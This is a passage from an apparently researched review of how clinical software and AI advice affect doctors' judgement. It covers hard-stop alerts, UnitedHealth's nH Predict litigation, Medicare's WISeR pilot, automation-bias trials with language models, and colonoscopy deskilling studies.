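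The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Of the 194 alerts, 57 per cent succeeded. In the control group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and the success rate was 13.5 per cent. The alert's success rate fell steadily after the first three months but was still above the control group's at the end.

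A doctor who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic would also count as a success by this measure, and something similar happened in the trial. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment when they should have. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because of these four cases, although Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the patients came to harm. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

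It's hard to tell from this trial whether the alert did more good than harm. Four delays among the 52 patients whose prescriptions triggered it is a high rate. But Strom and Schinnar point out that nobody had yet reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs. The board therefore had to weigh the delays without knowing how many bleeds the alert had prevented. Afterwards the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

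Later research mostly supports both halves of the result. In a 2018 systematic review, Powers and colleagues found that hard stops usually changed what clinicians did, but some studies also reported delayed care, a growing number of alerts, and clinicians avoiding the blocked option. Avoidance is hard for a hospital to detect because its figures improve when a doctor switches to a similar drug that isn't on the list, whether or not the patient is any safer.

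The Philadelphia alert enforced a fixed rule about a well-understood interaction, and its designers could name in advance one situation in which the rule was wrong. Nobody can list all the circumstances in which a statistical model that predicts cardiac events will be mistaken, so overriding a block based on such a model would require a person with the time and authority to agree with the doctor.

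### Preset orders

A preset order appears whenever a doctor opens the relevant form, and it can have a very large effect even though the doctor can change it in a second or two. In 2014 Penn Medicine changed its software so that prescriptions went out as the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber ticked a box for the brand-name version. Patel and colleagues found that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75 to 98 per cent.

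Few doctors feel strongly about brand names, so that was an easy case. Defaults are riskier when the right choice varies between patients. A dose that suits most adults may be too high for someone with failing kidneys, and a tired doctor may sign for it without looking. The hospital can't easily find out how often this happens, since a signature on an unchanged form looks the same whether the doctor agreed with the dose or didn't read the form.

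### Interruptive warnings

An interruptive warning delays the prescriber only as long as it takes to read a message and click. Such warnings can be quite accurate. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial that ran from August 2022 to April 2023, tested warnings for apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer anti-clotting drugs. A warning appeared whenever a prescription departed from the drug's label, for instance because the dose was wrong for the patient's kidney function. Incomplete data caused false alarms in 16 of 243 cases, or 6.6 per cent. Only one prescriber asked to be left out of the trial.

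Many warnings are less selective than that, and clinicians learn to click through them. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant. This is known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study. The danger is that clinicians will also dismiss an important warning out of habit.

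A high dismissal rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are at fault. In a study of outpatient prescribing published by Nanji and colleagues in 2014, prescribers dismissed about 53 per cent of warnings, and reviewers who checked a sample thought that roughly half of the dismissals were appropriate. The proportion ranged from 12 per cent for warnings about kidney function to 92 per cent for allergy warnings. One plausible reason is that allergy lists fill up with mild reactions from years ago, which the doctor can ask the patient about, while doctors can't detect poor kidney function without a blood test.

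These figures are for rule-based software, but they suggest a sensible way to decide how forceful any warning should be. If a hospital turned all its warnings into hard stops, doctors would have to phone the pharmacy about allergies that don't matter. The hospital would probably do better to delete most of the allergy warnings and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss.

### How an insurer can defeat a treating doctor's decision

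An insurer can stop a doctor's decision from being carried out without any access to the doctor's software. The doctor can order three more weeks of rehabilitation and nothing will block the order, but the patient gets the care only if somebody pays for it.

The most disputed example is nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which is owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Some members leave hospital too frail to go home and move to a skilled nursing facility. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

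Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that accuses the company of using nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care.

UnitedHealth Group, in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), denies this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company maintains that only the medical directors can refuse cover, and that they apply Medicare's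 criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the predictions to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the stay.

Even if all of this is true, the prediction could still matter a great deal. The insurer can end a stay only after someone has reviewed it. If coordinators let the prediction guide the schedule, a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days will face a review sooner than one with a predicted stay of 40. The prediction may then affect when a medical director considers a case, even if the director never sees it. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. It is therefore important to know how often coordinators depart from the predicted dates, but that information isn't public.

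The "90 per cent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and, as Potter explains, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be treated as the error rate for all denials, though it doesn't show that the remaining denials were sound either.

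The same problem affects the broader figures, though less severely. Medicare Advantage insurers turned down 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of those refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. A treating doctor who appeals therefore has a good chance of winning, but the insurer's decision usually stands because nobody appeals.

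### Where the lawsuits stand

As of December 2026, no court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The Lokken case began in November 2023, and in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the plaintiffs argue that software decided them instead. The case is unusually relevant to displacement because the court has to decide only whether the company kept its promise about who would decide claims, not whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation.

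The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is suggestive, but the insurer adopted the contractor and the tool at the same time, so either could have caused the increase.

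The argument has since turned to whether members overpaid for their insurance. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs contend that they did, because their premiums were supposed to pay for review by people. UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed this in its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September.

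*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may be pushed back, because Magistrate Judge Elkins asked both sides at the September hearing to propose extensions.

Two other large insurers face similar suits. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives Humana, which also used nH Predict, until 13 January 2027 to respond to the plaintiffs' request for class certification. A *Minute Order* (2026) from Judge Dale Drozd's court in California sets 23 December as the deadline for Cigna's response in its own case. The Cigna complaint concerns PxDx, a system that allegedly let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is right, a doctor formally made every decision, so a promise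 that physicians will decide offers little assurance without some idea of how long they spend on each claim.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Critics reasonably argue that because Medicare pays doctors for each service, they have a reason to order more than patients need. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the pilot requires doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to get approval before carrying out any of over a dozen procedures. CMS hired private technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI.

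The payment scheme is the most worrying part. The Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates the companies' pay from requests "that did not result in a paid claim". A contractor can therefore earn more when Medicare pays for less. CMS built in two safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, and the contractor forfeits its fee for a case if the patient appeals successfully. The second safeguard is a good idea, but its effect depends on how many patients appeal. If they appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage members do, contractors will keep their fees for most of the denials that an appeal would have reversed.

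The pilot has gone badly in some respects. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. The letters became public in October because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argues on the group's behalf that the government's use of automated decisions needs stronger legal limits. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), an earlier release of about 1,000 pages contained evidence of widespread delays and denials and some reports of harm to patients.

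Not all of this is evidence against the AI, since a programme that used only human reviewers could also lose paperwork and build up a backlog. The questionable denials are more relevant, but working out how many began with a software recommendation would require case-by-case data.

CMS replies that clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay and that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage and payment policies unchanged (The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). Officials also defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients who spoke to Tahir for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) called the trial "horrendous". Both sides could be right, because a patient who waits six weeks for an injection that Medicare has always covered has suffered a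 delay without any change in coverage policy.

The Medicare prior authorization pilot continues for now. In July the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

UnitedHealth and CMS both give assurances that a clinician is responsible for every refusal, but that clinician is the payer's reviewer, not the doctor who examined the patient. This arrangement can keep a human in the loop and still completely displace the treating doctor's judgement.

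### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Doctors may also follow a system because they fear being sued. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) note that doctors already have an incentive to follow guidelines because doing so lowers their legal risk, and expect doctors to rely on AI advice in a similar way.

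Two experiments suggest that this response would be rational. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient toward a doctor who accepted the advice than toward one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and provided standard care got no comparable protection.

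Accepting the software's advice to give standard treatment helped the doctor even though the treatment went wrong. It is hard to argue that a decision was unreasonable when it followed both ordinary practice and the software's advice.

In a 2025 study closer to the case of a doctor who rejects correct advice, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient was suing. If the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 73 per cent if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer the figures were 64 and 79 per cent. Compared with working without AI, using software that found the problem increased the radiologist's legal risk, while using software that missed it did not clearly reduce that risk.

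Participants were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so a defence lawyer can help a radiologist by giving jurors this information. If most of a system's warnings are false, a radiologist has to reject most of them, and jurors who know this are less likely to treat one mistaken rejection as carelessness.

Unlike real jurors, participants in these experiments read a short summary alone, without hearing experts or arguing with other jurors. Most malpractice disputes also settle before any jury hears them. But lawyers consider what a jury might do when they settle, and a doctor doesn't need precise odds to be worried. Suppose the doctor treating the 68-year-old thinks the software's cardiac warning is wrong. Admitting the patient anyway wastes a bed at worst, while sending the patient home creates a record of the doctor ignoring the software's warning. The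 doctor may well admit the patient without having changed their mind about the diagnosis.

### Workplace targets and workloads

Employers can exert the same pressure more directly by measuring how often staff agree with the system. The clearest evidence comes from naviHealth. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that internal documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide".

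A one per cent margin on a 20-day stay is about five hours, which leaves a coordinator practically no discretion over an individual patient. Managers may have meant the target as an average across many patients, in which case a coordinator could let one person stay longer but would have to make up the days by moving someone else out early. On either reading, the prediction is hard to describe as a guide if staff could lose their jobs or bonuses over it. The lawsuit may establish whether they could. The March order requires UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The company had objected that such records were sensitive and irrelevant.

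A target for agreement with the system is basically flawed because it penalises a coordinator who correctly spots that a patient needs another week as much as one who forgets to review the case. If the insurer measured results instead, such as readmissions, only the first coordinator would look good.

Little public evidence shows how common such targets are elsewhere. The rule at UC Davis differed in that it threatened nurses with discipline only if they rejected an alert and turned out to be wrong. But a nurse who can't be sure of being right has much the same reason to comply.

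An employer can also discourage disagreement with the system, without any rule against it, by leaving staff too little time to question it. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a system with a better record than its doctors. The clinic has the doctors check the system's output instead of assessing patients in full, and gives each of them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors can still reject any recommendation, but investigating one properly means falling behind on the rest. If a patient comes to harm, the doctor's name is on the decision. They borrow Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a doctor in this position, who takes the blame for the machine's mistakes and shields the manufacturer and the clinic that designed the workflow.

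## How advice and long reliance weaken independent judgement

Software can displace a doctor's judgement even if the hospital has no rule requiring doctors to follow it, hard stops, or managers counting dismissed warnings. A doctor who is free to reject a cardiac warning may still accept it without checking, and after years of relying on such warnings may no longer be able to check them. Experiments show fairly clearly that doctors accept wrong advice. There is much less evidence that they lose skills, and the findings of the best-known study have a serious rival explanation.

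### Acting on wrong advice and relying on silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Doctors make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because the software labelled a harmless shadow as cancer. They make errors of omission when they miss something the software didn't flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation.

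A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, measured errors of commission among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

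These drops somewhat overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. An inexperienced radiologist working alone would presumably have scored below 80 per cent.

In a 2026 study of errors of omission, Taib and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examine the same 60 screening mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

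Errors of omission are also harder to notice at work because the doctor has no message to disagree with. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse who was reassured by the absence of an alert would have had little basis for it.

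### Why doctors accept wrong advice, and how researchers measure it

The simplest explanation is that checking advice takes effort. Sánchez suggests that the effort depends on the kind of advice. If software draws a box around a suspicious spot, a radiologist can check it by looking inside the box. If a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it properly takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing from scratch, so accepting it saves a lot of work. Sánchez's suggestion is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

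Divided responsibility may also contribute. Two people who inspect the same work may each be less careful because they expect the other to catch mistakes, and a doctor can come to treat software as the other inspector. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could have a similar effect even when the doctor is just as careful. An ambiguous heart tracing may look more worrying to a doctor who has already read "probable cardiac event". A heavy workload probably makes all of this worse, since a doctor with four minutes per patient cannot check everything.

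Automation bias is difficult to measure just by watching doctors work. If a doctor agrees with wrong advice, the case may have been hard, and the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore need to know what the doctor would have decided without the advice. They can ask the same doctor to judge the same case twice, with enough time in between to forget it, as Taib and colleagues did. Or they can randomly assign doctors to groups, give every group the same cases and vary only the advice.

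### A randomised trial of doctors trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who understand language models could still be misled by them. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

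Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

A correct diagnosis earned only part of the score. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors had to give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a preferred diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

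Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received advice with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but the reported gap is 14.0 because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily put a few more of the stronger ones on one side, so an adjustment of two or three points isn't surprising. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7 points, includes both figures. For the preferred diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

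The average understates the harm from each planted error, because three of the six cases contained none. If both groups of doctors did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. Doctors also didn't have to look at the advice, and about 70 per cent in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

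Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the results don't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so the results also don't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The comparison group had good recommendations on all six cases, so part of the gap may come from help that the other group didn't get.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that any wrong information would have had this effect. A confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. According to the registration, a larger gap in scores would indicate stronger automation bias, which assumes that the errors misled doctors because they came from a machine.

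To settle this, researchers would need a third group of doctors who received the same errors from a human source, such as a consultant's note with the same wording. If that group did just as badly, the trial would have measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general. An earlier experiment suggests it would. In 2021 Gaube and colleagues gave physicians identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and Sánchez reports that it harmed their accuracy about equally under either label.

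The objection is probably right about the cause, but hospitals still have reason to worry. A senior colleague who misreads a case misleads one or two people, while a flaw in a widely used model can mislead every doctor who asks it a similar question. Hospitals also know from long experience which colleagues to trust on what, but they have much less experience with a model that its developer updated last month.

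### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In principle, a doctor who can see an AI system's reasons can spot bad ones. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

Researchers showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked them to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a mole. An image classifier also classified each photograph and was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

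GPT-4V had to explain whatever verdict the classifier had reached, and it could make a wrong verdict sound reasonable. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a real warning sign and was partly true of the picture.

When the AI's verdict was right, written explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the verdict alone. When it was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that explanations often made people more confident in their wrong answers. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people without medical training also found vague or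 generic explanations more convincing. These findings suggest that explanations may not help readers catch mistakes.

Doctors seemed to resist wrong advice. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph, with hundreds of possible answers. Correct advice helped the physicians a lot, while wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, says the effect of fluent explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

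That conclusion may be too generous to the doctors. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who was going to misdiagnose a rash might replace their own wrong answer with the software's, and the accuracy figures wouldn't change.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for differences in difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", the researchers' term for anyone who answered correctly only when the AI did. But that term would also fit a student who ignored the AI on every image it got wrong but didn't know the answer.

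There is better evidence that doctors use explanations differently. When they worked alone, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation was 0.49 among those who had written explanations. The explanations seem to have helped them recognise when they were likely to be right. Even so, doctors who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to defer, and the expert radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still followed many wrong suggestions. Expertise probably reduces the danger without removing it.

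### Rejecting good advice

A doctor can also fail by ignoring a system that is right. In Copenhagen, researchers built software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, recounts that on recorded calls it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. The researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls, where the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, and the dispatchers apparently carried on much as before.

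Nobody has established why. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and the dispatchers may not have had enough training with it. It also raised more false alarms for each correct one than the dispatchers did, and each false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need it, so some reluctance was sensible. But a dispatcher who distrusts every alert will also dismiss the correct ones, and an unrecognised cardiac arrest is usually fatal within minutes.

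The best-known medical example is a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Some doctors may have gained little from GPT-4 because they anchored on their first impression and dismissed answers that contradicted it, and others may not have known what to ask.

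The result of the 2024 trial shouldn't be taken as a permanent fact about doctors, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and doctors have had more practice with such tools. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk about four newer studies, says that language models can significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, though doctors remain vulnerable to the models' errors. The 2024 trial does show that a hospital could eliminate automation bias among its staff and still get nothing from the software, if they learned to distrust all its output. The aim has to be selective trust, and a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one way of encouraging it.

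### How advice can cause errors and still help

People can make both mistakes, so it isn't enough to ask whether advice ever misleads doctors. Suppose a group of doctors sees 1,000 patients, and the software's advice is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Cases | Doctors right without advice | Doctors right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 900 | 720 | 855 |
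| Advice is wrong | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 905 |

In the bottom 100 cases, the advice causes 30 errors. The doctors would have diagnosed these patients correctly without the software, and the errors can fairly be called automation bias. But the advice also corrects 135 diagnoses in the other 900 cases, so the total number of correct diagnoses rises from 800 to 905.

The doctors still make 95 errors with the advice, and in 45 of them the software was right and the doctor didn't follow it. A hospital that guarded only against automation bias would overlook nearly half of the remaining errors.

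Whether the advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. In this example, correct advice raises the doctors' success rate by 15 percentage points, from 80 to 95 per cent, and wrong advice lowers it by 30 points, to 50 per cent. If *r* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, the gains equal the losses when 15*r* = 30(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 2/3. The advice therefore helps overall if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

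This is why experiments with many planted errors can't show whether a hospital should buy a system. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases. If the advice in the example were wrong that often, the same doctors, with the same habits, would get 725 cases right with it and 800 without it. Such an experiment is a good way to find out whether doctors can be misled, but it greatly exaggerates how often this will happen.

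The skin study found the same pattern with real people. Written explanations did the most harm when the classifier was wrong, but they gave the public the largest overall improvement because the classifier was right five times out of six. The improvement was 7.7 percentage points with written explanations, compared with 4.8 for the verdict alone.

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence that the total can rise in practice. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screening rounds with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, although that difference could easily be chance. That rate should have been higher with AI if the readers had been missing many cancers that it failed to flag. The trial didn't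 measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

A better total doesn't make the 30 errors acceptable if the hospital could easily avoid them. They also affect different patients from the ones who benefit. The example assumes that the doctors' unaided ability stays at 80 per cent however long they use the software.

### Does reliance erode skill?

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system to do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provided the first direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, or at least of something like it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which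 the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and then used it on some days but not others. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

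A fall of six points is large enough to matter, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The fall was also unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

The main weakness is that the centres' workload rose when they introduced the AI. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to work through their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase could explain the fall. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors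 were hurrying. The patients also differed between the two periods, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The results on days with AI also fit the workload explanation. The detection rate on those days was 25.3 per cent, no better than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. In randomised trials, this kind of software raises the rate by about eight percentage points. If doctors had only become worse at working without the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before. Something seems to have lowered detection on all days, and fatigue or haste would have that effect.

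Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them also alternated between working with and without it, and did unusually badly without it. This could also be true. Either way, a manager at one of these centres who compared AI-assisted days only with AI-free days would have concluded that the software was working well.

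Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. More likely, they had got used to the software pointing things out and looked less actively when it was off. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. Lapsed attention could harm patients just as much as lost skill, but a doctor should be able to regain attention more quickly.

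### What happened after researchers took the AI away

A Norwegian study makes permanent loss of skill look less likely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

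The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The results are consistent with a small lasting decline among the experienced doctors, but not with one as large as the Polish fall.

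The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues infer that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring about a doctor who changes hospitals, but less so about ordinary practice, where a doctor uses the software for years and then has to work without it on a day when it fails.

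Another possible explanation for the Norwegian result is that some doctors used the software too little to become dependent on it. It didn't help the experienced doctors at all, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have disliked it and used it half-heartedly. The study also left out polyps smaller than five millimetres, where this kind of software helps a good deal, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

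In a 2026 study discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after a hospital introduced AI. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss due to AI. Still, of the three colonoscopy studies so far, only the one with the sudden rise in workload found a decline.

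### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An experienced doctor who relies on AI has already learned to reason without it, but a student may not have. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, made this argument in the *Guardian* in August 2026. According to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might relearn it, but one who never learned might not be able to.

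They describe what happens when a teacher asks a trainee to list the possible diagnoses for a patient. In the past the trainee would struggle, produce an incomplete list, and learn from the omissions, sometimes with embarrassment. Now the trainee can ask OpenEvidence and immediately get a nearly perfect list, including possibilities they had not considered. The patient may be better off that day, but the trainee does not learn from attempting the list and discovering what they missed.

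Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches students and residents, reports a similar divide in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026). Bedard is confident of having mastered a doctor's work and uses AI to keep up with changing facts. A student who hasn't yet mastered that work can't divide it with AI in the same way.

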